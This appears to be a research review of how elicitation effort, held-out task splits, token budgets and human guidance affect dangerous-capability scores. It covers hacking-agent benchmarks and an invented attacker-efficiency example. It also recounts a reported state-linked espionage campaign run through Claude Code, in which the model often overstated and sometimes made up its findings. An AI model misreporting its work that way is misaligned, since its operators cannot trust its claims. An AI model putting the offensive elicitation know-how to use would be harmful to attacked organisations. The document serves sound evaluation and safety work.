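The assumption of independent draws is a bigger problem for human-tuned elicitation. Dodge and colleagues derived their formula for random search, in which no try depends on the results of earlier ones, but a human elicitor reads what went wrong and writes the next prompt to fix it. Suppose the five scores came in the order 10%, 12%, 15%, 20%, 30%, with each prompt correcting the main failure of the last. The formula gives an expected best of 23.6% after three tries, but this elicitor had reached only 15%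 by then. The formula's curve also flattens as it approaches 30%, although the elicitor's scores were still rising when the work stopped. Dodge and colleagues call manual search the least reproducible kind, since different people make different decisions, and they make no claim about what further tries would achieve.

Programs that rewrite their own best prompt also violate the assumption. For either kind of tuning, the scores in chronological order are more informative than the curve, which is one reason to log each iteration.

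### Keeping the scored tasks apart

The usual remedy for the selection effect is to score the chosen prompt on tasks that weren't used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why this is necessary even though the model's weights stay the same and it can't memorise the answers. The people or programs choosing the prompt have seen the scores, and their choice makes the final estimate too optimistic.

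Prompts and scaffolds can also overfit, meaning they become suited to the particular tasks used to develop them. An elicitor who has read failed transcripts will write instructions that prevent those failures, and some of them will be useless or harmful on other tasks. This can happen even when the scores have no noise.

The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

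- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, on which evaluators experiment by hand and get a feel for how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning, and the Network calls tuning on that set one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It offers the percentages as a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of tasks in a set is usually what matters. If a benchmark has many thousands of questions, evaluators don't need most of them for tuning.

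With 50 tasks, the split might be 3, 35 and 12. If the chosen prompt has a true success rate of 20%, its score on the 12 evaluation tasks is right on average but has a standard error of 11.5 points, and the prompt has a 7% chance of passing none of them. The split therefore replaces a bias of about 11 points with noise of about the same size. Hu and Tang found a similar limit when they measured how much their rewritten instructions had improved. Using 64 fresh items removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

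Separate tasks also introduce an error in the other direction. Van Hasselt (2013) reports in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the highest observed average among several options tends to overestimate the best option's true performance, most of all when the options are equally good. Splitting the data tends to underestimate it, because noise sometimes leads the evaluator to choose an option that isn't the best. He cites an experiment on a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. Picking its best setting and reporting the result on the same data gave an estimated error rate of 41.7%, while a careful split gave 54.2%. For most problems of interest, no method is unbiased in every case.

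In a dangerous capability evaluation, the score on fresh tasks is therefore a fair estimate for the prompt the evaluator chose, but it may be lower than what a threat actor could get with a better prompt. Which error matters more depends on the conclusion. If the best score on the tuning tasks is inflated but still far below the level of concern, correcting it would only strengthen the case that these prompts don't bring out the capability. But a developer needs fresh tasks to claim that elicitation raised performance by ten points, or that one model is more dangerous than another.

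### Suites too small to split

Dangerous capability suites are often too small for a three-way split. Splitting a suite of 20 long practical tasks would leave four to six for the final score. With five tasks, each pass is worth 20 percentage points, and a model with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of passing none. The Network's guide doesn't formally cover agentic evaluations, in which a model acts over many steps, though the Network thinks many of the practices apply.

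More attempts per task can help a little. In the example of 20 equally good prompts, averaging five attempts at each of the 50 tasks would cut the selection effect from about 11 points to 5. The extra attempts wouldn't show whether a prompt was overfitted to those tasks.

Evaluators can also divide the same tasks in several ways and average the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for prompt searches. After the search, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of tasks that the search never used. The evaluator then splits this pool repeatedly, using one part to give each prompt a weight and the other to score the weighted combination. Each task can serve both purposes, but never in the same split. In the paper's main experiments the weights are nearly equal, since a prompt that scores 30% gets only about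 1.2 times the weight of one that scores 10%. The result is therefore closer to the shortlist's average score than to its best prompt's score, which is not ideal for estimating what a determined user could reach.

Repeating the whole tuning process on each split would avoid the need for a separate pool of tasks, but it suits programs much better than people. A program can restart with no memory of earlier tasks, but a person can't forget the transcripts they have read, so human-tuned elicitation needs tasks that the elicitor has never seen. Those tasks no longer count as unseen once someone has studied the failures on them and changed the prompt in response.

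METR lets evaluators correct spurious failures on the test set, which departs from strict separation and gives the model a second attempt at any task that is rerun. If evaluators reran every failed task once, a model with a 20% chance of passing each task would score 36% without any improvement. METR limits this effect by allowing reruns only for failures with an identified, fixable cause.

METR treats a development score significantly above the test score as a possible sign of overfitting, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. Some gap is normal even when the content of the winning prompt isn't overfitted to the development tasks. If twenty prompts each had a true success rate of 20%, the best score among them on 35 development tasks would be about 33% by chance, while the winning prompt's expected test score would still be 20%. On a small test set, chance can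 also hide a real gap or create a false one.

An evaluator can't tell from the gap alone whether tuning did any harm. An inflated development score is harmless if the evaluator reports only the test score. But a prompt full of advice about the development tasks may do worse on the test set than a plainer one would have, in which case the test score understates the model's capability. METR suggests checking for this by also testing a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks.

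## How much difference does elicitation effort make?

Published estimates of the gain from elicitation effort range from none detectable to 95 percentage points. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the studies' starting points. A bare prompt and a tight token limit leave a lot of room for improvement, while a good scaffold and a large budget may leave little. The studies also varied different kinds of effort, and few varied only one kind at a time.

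### Human tuning

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed older published results for fourteen techniques, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Because the original papers used different benchmarks, the review converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, the gain is 5 if a model trained with computation C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with 5C performs without it.

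Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often establish only a minimum gain. For instance, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. On those benchmarks, the gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Asking models to reason step by step was equivalent to more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. Having a verifier choose the best of 100 solutions was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase on one mathematics benchmark, though each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

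Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many exceeded 20. Epoch AI's page of the same title summarizes this as "5 to 20x", and UK AISI gives the same range when it explains why elicitation matters. Some results fell well outside that range. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks.

The review is also of limited use for planning an elicitation project today. It did not estimate the human labour each technique required, so readers can't work out the gain per hour. It relied on the papers that introduced each technique, and researchers seldom publish techniques that failed. Many current models already reason step by step by default, so evaluators can't get that gain again by adding the technique.

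METR measured the effect of elicitation more directly in 2024, with agents built on GPT-4. It tested them on a mix of new tasks that had not informed its scaffold, so that overfitting would not inflate the result. According to a machine-written summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, OpenAI's own post-training improved the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's further work on prompts and tools brought a smaller gain that was not statistically significant.

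METR thought it likely that someone could do significantly better, especially with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service, so the second result doesn't show that further elicitation is useless. METR also noted that the tasks might make post-training look more powerful than it is. If most of them were just at the edge of what GPT-4 agents could do, a slight improvement would turn many failures into successes.

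Later in 2024, a small amount of work had a much larger effect. METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini for apparently about ten days. A few changes to the scaffold raised performance substantially, though neither model exceeded the best public model that METR had evaluated. Many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, and METR said that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do. Scores were still rising when access ended, so the final results depended partly on how long METR had to test.

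The largest reported gains are in cybersecurity, where several teams have retested models on benchmarks that others had already used. Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two cases in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% on one type of memory-error test and 24% on a more advanced type. Google's Project Zero security team then raised these to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises from a high-school competition, the reported rate rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation.

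In such comparisons, the model may have changed along with the elicitation. Petrov and Volkov attribute both InterCode-CTF figures to GPT-4o, but they take the lower one from a 2023 paper, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Part of the 52-point rise may come from using a newer model. People are also probably more likely to retell cases where a retest changed the score dramatically than cases where it barely changed.

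Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, tried opening elicitation to outsiders. In March 2025, Palisade and the training platform Hack The Box invited teams to enter AI agents in a 48-hour contest with 20 hacking challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own older agent, React&Plan, would solve about half the challenges. React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. These four tied for the top score, so it was probably not just the luckiest of several attempts.

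The effort behind those scores varied widely. The CAI team had spent about 500 developer-hours on its scaffold. Another entrant spent 17 hours modifying existing tools and adjusting prompts, mostly to stop the model from guessing answers and make it inspect each task before choosing a strategy. Palisade's second agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, with a prompt for this kind of challenge. All three solved 19 of the 20 tasks. Each could have solved only one more, so the contest couldn't show whether CAI's extra 483 hours had improved its agent.

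The agents' results differed more in a harder contest later that month. Of 62 challenges, CAI solved 20, Palisade's Claude Code solved 5 and React&Plan solved 2. CAI's 500 hours of work may have contributed to its lead, but about two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with another machine. Palisade had not designed its scaffold for that, which may explain much of the gap. Each team also designed its own agent, so neither contest isolates the effect of hours of work from the effects of skill, scaffold or choice of model.

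A difference between scaffolds is easier to interpret when the model is the same. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60% on a set of puzzles with a standard scaffold that treats all providers' models alike, and 95% with a scaffold that uses the model provider's features for managing context during long runs. The lower score is fairer to compare with other models' scores. For a dangerous capability, the higher score could be more relevant, since a threat actor who pays for access may also get the provider's features. The 35-point gap doesn't measure the return on effort, because it doesn't account for the hours spent on either scaffold.

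### More computation

Token budgets are easier to study than human work because one experiment can cover many budgets. The evaluator runs the model once with a large budget and records how many tokens it has used when it reaches the answer. A run that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a success under a limit of 20 million and a failure under a limit of 10 million. The model, task and run are the same under both limits. However, an agent might have worked differently if it had been told it had a smaller budget.

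In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used this method at UK AISI to test six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Every model had the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the conversation grew too long and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. The table gives the average gain from extending the usual token budget.

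| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
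| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two largest gains varied a lot between models. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving about one and a half more tasks.

The tiny gains in software engineering depend on the choice of baseline. McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range, where models already have millions of tokens. The Decoder's article on the same research gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from one million to ten million tokens. An evaluator could therefore describe extra computation as very important or almost irrelevant on the same benchmark. A high baseline doesn't explain the HealthBench result, because the usual budget there was small and a budget more than 600 times as large still made almost no difference. McFadyen and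 colleagues suggest that performance on its questions may depend mainly on the model's existing knowledge, but they can't rule out problems with the scaffold or the automatic grader.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed UK AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. One was a suite of 71 short hacking tasks, which ten models attempted with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving at the limit, but by a lenient criterion. The researchers divided the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to get a rate per tenfold increase, and counted a rate of at least one point as improvement. With five runs at each task, a model has 355 runs, so two additional successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet the criterion. The Decoder's figures give a better idea of the size of the effect, with about 8% of the cyber tasks solved only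 when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some needing 50 million.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to UK AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it. UK AISI points out that any fixed budget has this bias, because longer tasks need more tokens and so are cut off first. These longer tasks are often the most important for judging danger.

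A budget of 100 million tokens wasn't always enough to find a model's limit. Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on The Last Ones were still improving at that point. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens when UK AISI tested it.

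UK AISI and the security company Irregular concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand the cyber capabilities of recent models. Large budgets matter mainly on tasks that are hard for the model. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite of short exercises, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. More computation can't raise those success rates much, so evaluators need harder tasks instead.

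Newer models tended to do more with a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. On all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on most of them the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Newer models didn't consistently need fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. If this pattern continues, testing this year's model with a budget that was adequate for last year's will miss more of what the model can do.

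More computation doesn't help with every kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also applied lower budget limits to completed runs, measuring budgets in dollars as well as tokens. Success on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, rose with the budget because agents could explore for longer and execute more commands. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work, extra spending didn't meaningfully improve results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on that benchmark and cost less than some of its competitors.

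The way an evaluator divides a budget can matter as much as its size. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It added less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget. Independent runs suit questions that a model can answer quickly, whereas a long task may need most of the budget for a single attempt. The larger gains also depend on someone being able to recognise the right answer among ten, which is doubtful for medical advice.

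### Machine tuning

Computation can go into improving an agent's set-up as well as into longer runs. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much a hacking agent could improve without any human expertise. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model they could run and retrain themselves. They used 54 InterCode-CTF tasks to develop the agent and another 36 to test it. Eight hours of computation on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, raised the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

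The baseline agent succeeded 58% of the time on a single attempt, so a 40% relative improvement put the rate above 81%. But the improved agent could make repeated attempts. If every task had a 58% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts would raise the rate to 1 − 0.42², or 82%, without any tuning. Repetition alone would have achieved less because the real tasks differed in difficulty. Even so, the 40% doesn't isolate the effect of better prompts or training.

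The same study includes a more informative comparison of two methods that were allowed the same number of attempts. In one, the agent simply tried again. In the other, the model read its last failed attempt and wrote additional instructions for the next. The second method, which is machine tuning in the strict sense, solved more tasks and needed only one extra call to the model for each rewrite.

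The model rewrote its instructions on the same tasks used to score it, which would normally be a serious error. Wei and colleagues allowed this because success is obvious in many hacking tasks, so a real attacker could also learn from each failure. That only works if the attacker can try again. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords would not allow dozens of attempts, so the agent would have to improve before attempting the target.

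Wei and colleagues tested two ways of doing that, and both helped less predictably. They fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs from the development tasks. Five passes through these runs improved its performance on the test tasks, but ten passes made its attempts less varied, so making several attempts helped less. They also had the model redesign its own scaffold, using only each version's development score as feedback. This produced some better versions, but the results fluctuated greatly from one version to the next.

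Comparing these results with the 92% score on InterCode-CTF, which followed five weeks of human elicitation, would reveal little about whether people or programs are better at elicitation, because the two projects used different models, baselines and rules for counting attempts. A fair test would give both methods the same model, development tasks and number of attempts, then score their final set-ups on the same unseen tasks. It would have to report person-hours and computation separately, because the two methods use them in very different proportions. The methods could also work well together. Wei and colleagues note that a real adversary could add tools or study the agent's failures by hand, which their experiment did not allow.

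### Help while the model works

The smallest useful form of help is probably telling a model that its answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on their five main benchmarks. After each submission, the model received a neutral acknowledgement in one condition and was told whether the submission was correct in the other, or given a partial score on HealthBench. No person intervened, but the answer key provided some of the feedback that an expert supervisor would give.

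On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. The feedback had no significant effect on whether models eventually solved tasks in the other three benchmarks. It seems to help most when a model can produce other plausible answers but can't detect that its current one is wrong.

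Even the condition without feedback was generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. McFadyen and colleagues also scored runs on only the first or the last submission, which is arguably closer to normal use. This lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

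Experts can tell a model much more than whether its answer is right or wrong. *From Tasks to Turns* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared expert-style with ordinary-style guidance on three sets of tasks. On 15 command-line tasks, the average quality score was 81.0% with expert-style guidance and 70.7% with ordinary-style guidance. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, simulated both kinds of user and sent instructions to another model, which did the tasks.

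The result is hard to apply to real experts because the same model simulated both the "expert" and the "ordinary user", with the same knowledge but different instructions on how to behave. Across the three sets of tasks, the "expert" messages contained new information about twice as often as the "ordinary user" messages (15.7% against 7.6%) and corrections somewhat more often (41.0% against 35.6%). The study could not measure the advantage of a human specialist who may know things that neither model knows.

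The 10-point difference is also uncertain. With 15 tasks, a single task that goes from always failing to always succeeding moves the average by 6.7 points, and Wang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the comparison. Expert-style guidance did no better on the other two sets, which were too easy to show a benefit. It scored 98.6% on code repair, where ordinary-style guidance scored 100%, and both scored 100% on mathematics.

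Guidance also roughly doubled the computation on code repair. The average task took about 16,800 tokens when the model worked alone and 34,200 with guidance, including the simulated user's tokens. An evaluator who counted only the working model's tokens would have missed nearly half of the computation.

Wang and colleagues also analysed 85 sessions with real users. They restarted the agent from a point before a user's message and again from a later point, each time letting it finish without further help. The results were equally good in 409 of 506 comparisons, better from the later point in 49 and worse in 48. The interval between the two points could include the agent's own work, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the message. They still suggest that a typical message from an ordinary user makes little difference to whether the task succeeds.

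Human help can be written in advance rather than given in response to what the model does. Cybench (2024), for example, has a condition in which the model works through a list of subtasks instead of attempting the whole problem at once. Every model gets the same list, so the comparison between models is fairer than it would be if an expert improvised, but a model that succeeds in this condition still depends on a plan someone else wrote.

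### What real users achieve

In most of these studies, specialists or programs did the elicitation, but in a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, novices did it. The 153 participants did biology laboratory work with or without mid-2025 language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few completions, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of working without models to 6 points in favour of using them. The trial therefore gives no sign that models helped novices finish the sequence, but it doesn't rule out that they nearly doubled the completion rate.

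The trial varied access to models, not the effort people put into using them. It is relevant to elicitation because it tests an assumption that many evaluators make when they apply scores obtained by specialists to less skilled threat actors. Specialists might get excellent laboratory advice from a model that novices can't question well, and novices may fail at the lab work even with good advice. Finding out which problem matters more would require another group of novices using the same models with prompts and tools prepared by specialists.

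### Hours and skill

None of these studies isolates the effect of the elicitor's skill, which would require comparing people of different ability who have the same model, tasks, computation and number of hours. In each of Palisade's contests, the teams faced the same challenges, but their skill, hours, models and computation could all differ. Wang and colleagues represented expertise as a style of writing. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold, so their results cover the effect of computation but not whatever a skilled person could have added.

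The missing experiment is feasible. An evaluator could recruit ten experienced elicitors and ten newcomers, give each of them 40 hours with the same model and development tasks, and score their final set-ups on unseen tasks. This would take 800 person-hours, less than half the 1,920 that the core team spends in the sample report by McCaslin and colleagues. Differences within each group would also show how much the outcome depends on who does the work.

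The same experiment could measure how success changes with hours worked. Each participant would save a copy of their set-up after 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours, and the evaluator would score all the copies at the end and plot the results, much as McFadyen and colleagues plotted success against tokens. Participants would have to wait until the end to see any scores, or they would start tuning their set-ups to the test tasks.

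## Should automated and human-guided elicitation be reported separately?

Calling elicitation "manual" or "automated" conflates who tuned the set-up with whether anyone helped the model during the scored runs. These can vary independently, which gives four combinations, and the same model can get a different score on the same task under each.

Suppose an evaluator builds a small practice network and has a model try to break into it 100 times under each of four conditions. Machine tuning costs $500 in computation, and human tuning takes specialists 120 hours. In each guided run, a security professional spends two hours watching the model and correcting it. These figures and the scores in the table are invented.

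| | Unaided runs | Runs guided by a security professional |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-tuned | 20% succeed. Measures what the model does alone when no specialist has prepared it for the task. Informs the risk of a model acting alone | 40% succeed. Measures what a professional gets from a set-up they didn't have to build. Informs the risk from one skilled user with ready-made tools |
| Human-tuned | 35% succeed. Measures what the model does alone once specialists have built its set-up. Informs the risk from a novice who runs a tool that experts made and shared | 60% succeed. Measures what specialists get when they both build the set-up and supervise the model. Informs the risk from an expert team |

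A reader who saw only the 20% and the 60% would credit "human elicitation" with 40 points and could not tell at what stage the people helped. Human tuning adds 15 points to the unaided runs and 20 to the guided ones. Guidance adds 20 points with machine tuning and 25 with human tuning. The scores for human tuning alone (35%) and guidance with machine tuning (40%) are too close to rank, since the standard error of their difference is about 7 points, but they would be evidence about different risks even if they were equal.

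Some cells match their risks only roughly. A company usually runs its models in scaffolds that engineers have tuned, so the 35% is also relevant to the risk of such a model acting alone. Neither guided score applies to a novice who chats with the model, because a professional guided those runs. The evaluator would have to repeat them with novices, who might help the model little or even make it perform worse.

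### Arguments for separate results

No one appears to have published a proposal to report automated and human-guided elicitation separately. In its guide, the International Network asks for the same documentation whether people or a language model refined the prompts. METR limits its 2024 protocol to risks from autonomous systems and recommends separate evaluations for other risks, which divides evaluations by threat rather than by elicitation method.

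Redwood Research comes closer by distinguishing two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model by scaffolding or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts a limit on how dangerously the model might perform if something it encounters in deployment unlocks the behaviour. Either purpose could involve people or programs, so the distinction doesn't settle how to report the method. The case for separate reporting has to rest on less direct arguments.

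One argument for reporting them separately is that automated elicitation is easier to repeat and extrapolate. An evaluator can run the same tuning program on next year's model, or run it five times on this year's to see how much the result varies, and can state the price in dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. To extrapolate computation, the evaluator can give the tuning program ten times the budget and measure the result. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate what ten times as many specialists would have achieved. Separate results show readers how much of the score depends on human work, which is harder to extrapolate.

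Machine tuning can also make comparisons between models fairer. The International Network notes that using one prompt for every model makes the test uniform, but a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by fixing the tuning program and its budget while letting the final prompts differ. With human tuning, one model may score higher because its elicitor was more skilled or already knew how the model tends to behave. A tuning program can also favour one model, but at least every model gets the same program.

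Human guidance can make a comparison between systems nearly meaningless. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports that the developers of Google's mathematics agent, Aletheia, pasted in the problem statements unchanged and filtered the outputs with a prompt they had fixed beforehand. Aletheia offered solutions to only six of the ten problems, and most of the expert reviewers judged all six correct when the better of two runs was counted for each problem. According to the same paper, experts accepted five of OpenAI's solutions, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had produced them with human guidance and did not disclose what that guidance was. Outsiders can learn very little about the two systems by comparing six with five when they don't know what people contributed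 to OpenAI's result. Aletheia's six is also somewhat generous, since the individual runs solved four and five problems, and experts had to pick the better answer.

The last argument is about scale. It depends on whether anyone helped during the run, and hardly at all on who did the tuning. Tuning is mostly a one-off cost, but guidance takes expert time on every attempt. Suppose attackers in the invented example have 200 specialist hours and a thousand similar targets. They have at least three options:

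- They spend 120 hours building a set-up and leave it to run unaided against all the targets. At 35%, they break into about 350.
- They take the machine-tuned set-up and spend all 200 hours guiding it. They can attempt 100 targets and break into about 40.
- They spend 120 hours on tuning and the other 80 on guidance. They can attempt 40 targets and break into about 24.

The option with the highest success rate does the least damage, assuming that computation is cheap, failed attempts have no consequences, and success against one target doesn't depend on success against another. If the attackers care about a single valuable target, the 60% is the relevant figure. A report that gave only one of the two scores would mislead readers about one of these threats.

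### Problems with the labels

People write the tuning program, decide what it may change and choose when it stops, so every machine-tuned result depends partly on human skill. The label can still be useful if it depends on when people made those choices. A result is machine-tuned if nobody changed the set-up in response to the model's performance on these tasks or similar ones. Google's engineers presumably put a great deal of skill into Aletheia, but they fixed the filtering prompt before they saw its answers to the ten problems. A team that keeps rewriting its tuning program until the development score rises is tuning by hand and should report its result as human-guided.

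The labels are harder to apply when a model does the tuning itself, sometimes in the middle of a scored run. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. While it waited for Apple's decision, the agent started delegating its status checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Nobody had suggested this, so the improvement is part of what the model achieved unaided.

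If a second, stronger model rewrites the prompts, the score includes that model's skill, much as a human-tuned score includes the elicitor's. The same is true if a second model gives hints during the run. The run is still unaided because no person intervened, but the result depends on both models. The label "machine-tuned" is therefore incomplete unless the report names the model that did the tuning.

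A more practical worry is that separate reporting would give evaluators an excuse to publish only the easier, machine-tuned result. In the invented example, a developer who reported just the 20% would be leaving out most of the danger. A tuning program searches among the changes its designers allowed, whereas a skilled person may notice that the model keeps misreading an error message and build a new tool to fix that. This is a good reason to require human-tuned results for serious risks, but not to merge them with the machine-tuned ones. If machine tuning alone produces an alarming score, the evaluator learns something important without using specialist time on that model, but if the score is low, people still need to try tuning the model themselves.

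### When the misuse is guided

Perhaps the best objection to relying on unaided results is that people who misuse models often supervise them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a rare estimate of how the human operators and the model divided the work. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations.

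Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while human effort made up 10 to 20% of the total. People chose the targets and approved the move from one stage to the next. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one of its examples of a single stage, the model works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, which would make the operator's share of the combined time between 1 and 14%.

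These percentages describe amounts of work and can't be converted into success rates. A few minutes of human judgement might have been a formality, or the campaign might have failed without them. There is some reason to think they mattered, because Anthropic found that the model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its claims. The estimate would also miss any hours the group spent building its framework or checking results elsewhere, because Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted that security critics were sceptical of Anthropic's account.

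In the two-by-two table, the campaign belongs with the expert team, since people built the framework and intervened while it ran. But the model worked unaided for hours at a time. To anticipate a campaign like this, an evaluator would need both results in the human-tuned row, because the gap between them shows how much the operators' decisions contributed.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety evaluations should study people using the model. In most current tests, according to the paper, people only judge the model's outputs. Red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, tend to end once that output appears, so they don't show whether a user could have acted on it. They also rarely measure what the same person could have done with a search engine. The paper recommends measuring harmful uplift, the increase in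 a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

They recommend measuring performance in at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools (H), the model working alone (A), and people working with the model (HA). The uplift ratio is U = HA/H. The synergy ratio, S = HA/max(H, A), is above 1 only if people working with the model outperform both people alone and the model alone.

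The model-alone condition shows whether a user contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. In the invented example, if professionals succeed 30% of the time without the model and 60% with the human-tuned set-up, U is 2. If the model alone reaches 35%, S is about 1.7, so the professionals are adding a lot. If novices instead succeed 2% of the time without the model and 35% with it, U is 17.5 but S is 1, so the novices are adding nothing. The model-alone score is then a good guide to what novices can do with the model. It would be a poor guide where the user has to do skilled work by hand, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with models did no better than those without.

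The uplift ratio has weaknesses as a headline figure. The novices' ratio is almost nine times the professionals', although novices succeed much less often. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model gives people a new capability. But if unassisted novices have a 1% chance of success, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 will succeed, so a small study could easily produce an infinite ratio by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues do ask for much larger studies than usual, with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

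Studies of that size can take months, and new models arrive faster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a statistical model that predicts uplift from a new model's benchmark scores. Evaluators would then repeat the human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set threshold. Automated and guided results would serve different purposes under this approach, which is another reason for reporting them separately. A statistical model fitted to scores from automated elicitation would give wrong predictions if someone later applied it to scores that specialists had spent weeks improving.

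### Grades of human involvement

The labels "unaided" and "guided" are crude, since a guided run could involve anything from a single approval to a hundred corrections. Several groups have proposed finer scales, most of them for AI systems that do scientific research.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels of human intervention, from a tool that performs only the calculations people request to a system that makes discoveries on its own. It stresses that the levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels that combine control of the workflow, execution of the tasks and authority to validate the results. *ZGCM-1* (2026) also has five levels, with definitions specific to activities such as running and monitoring experiments.

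The same level number means different things on different scales. In *ZGCM-1*, an AI at level 2 of experimentation launches experiments from fixed templates. In *AutoResearch AI*, a level 2 system may run a whole research pipeline if people verify the results. Combining several things in one level also hides whether people checked the result after the run or corrected the model during it, which is the distinction that matters for elicitation.

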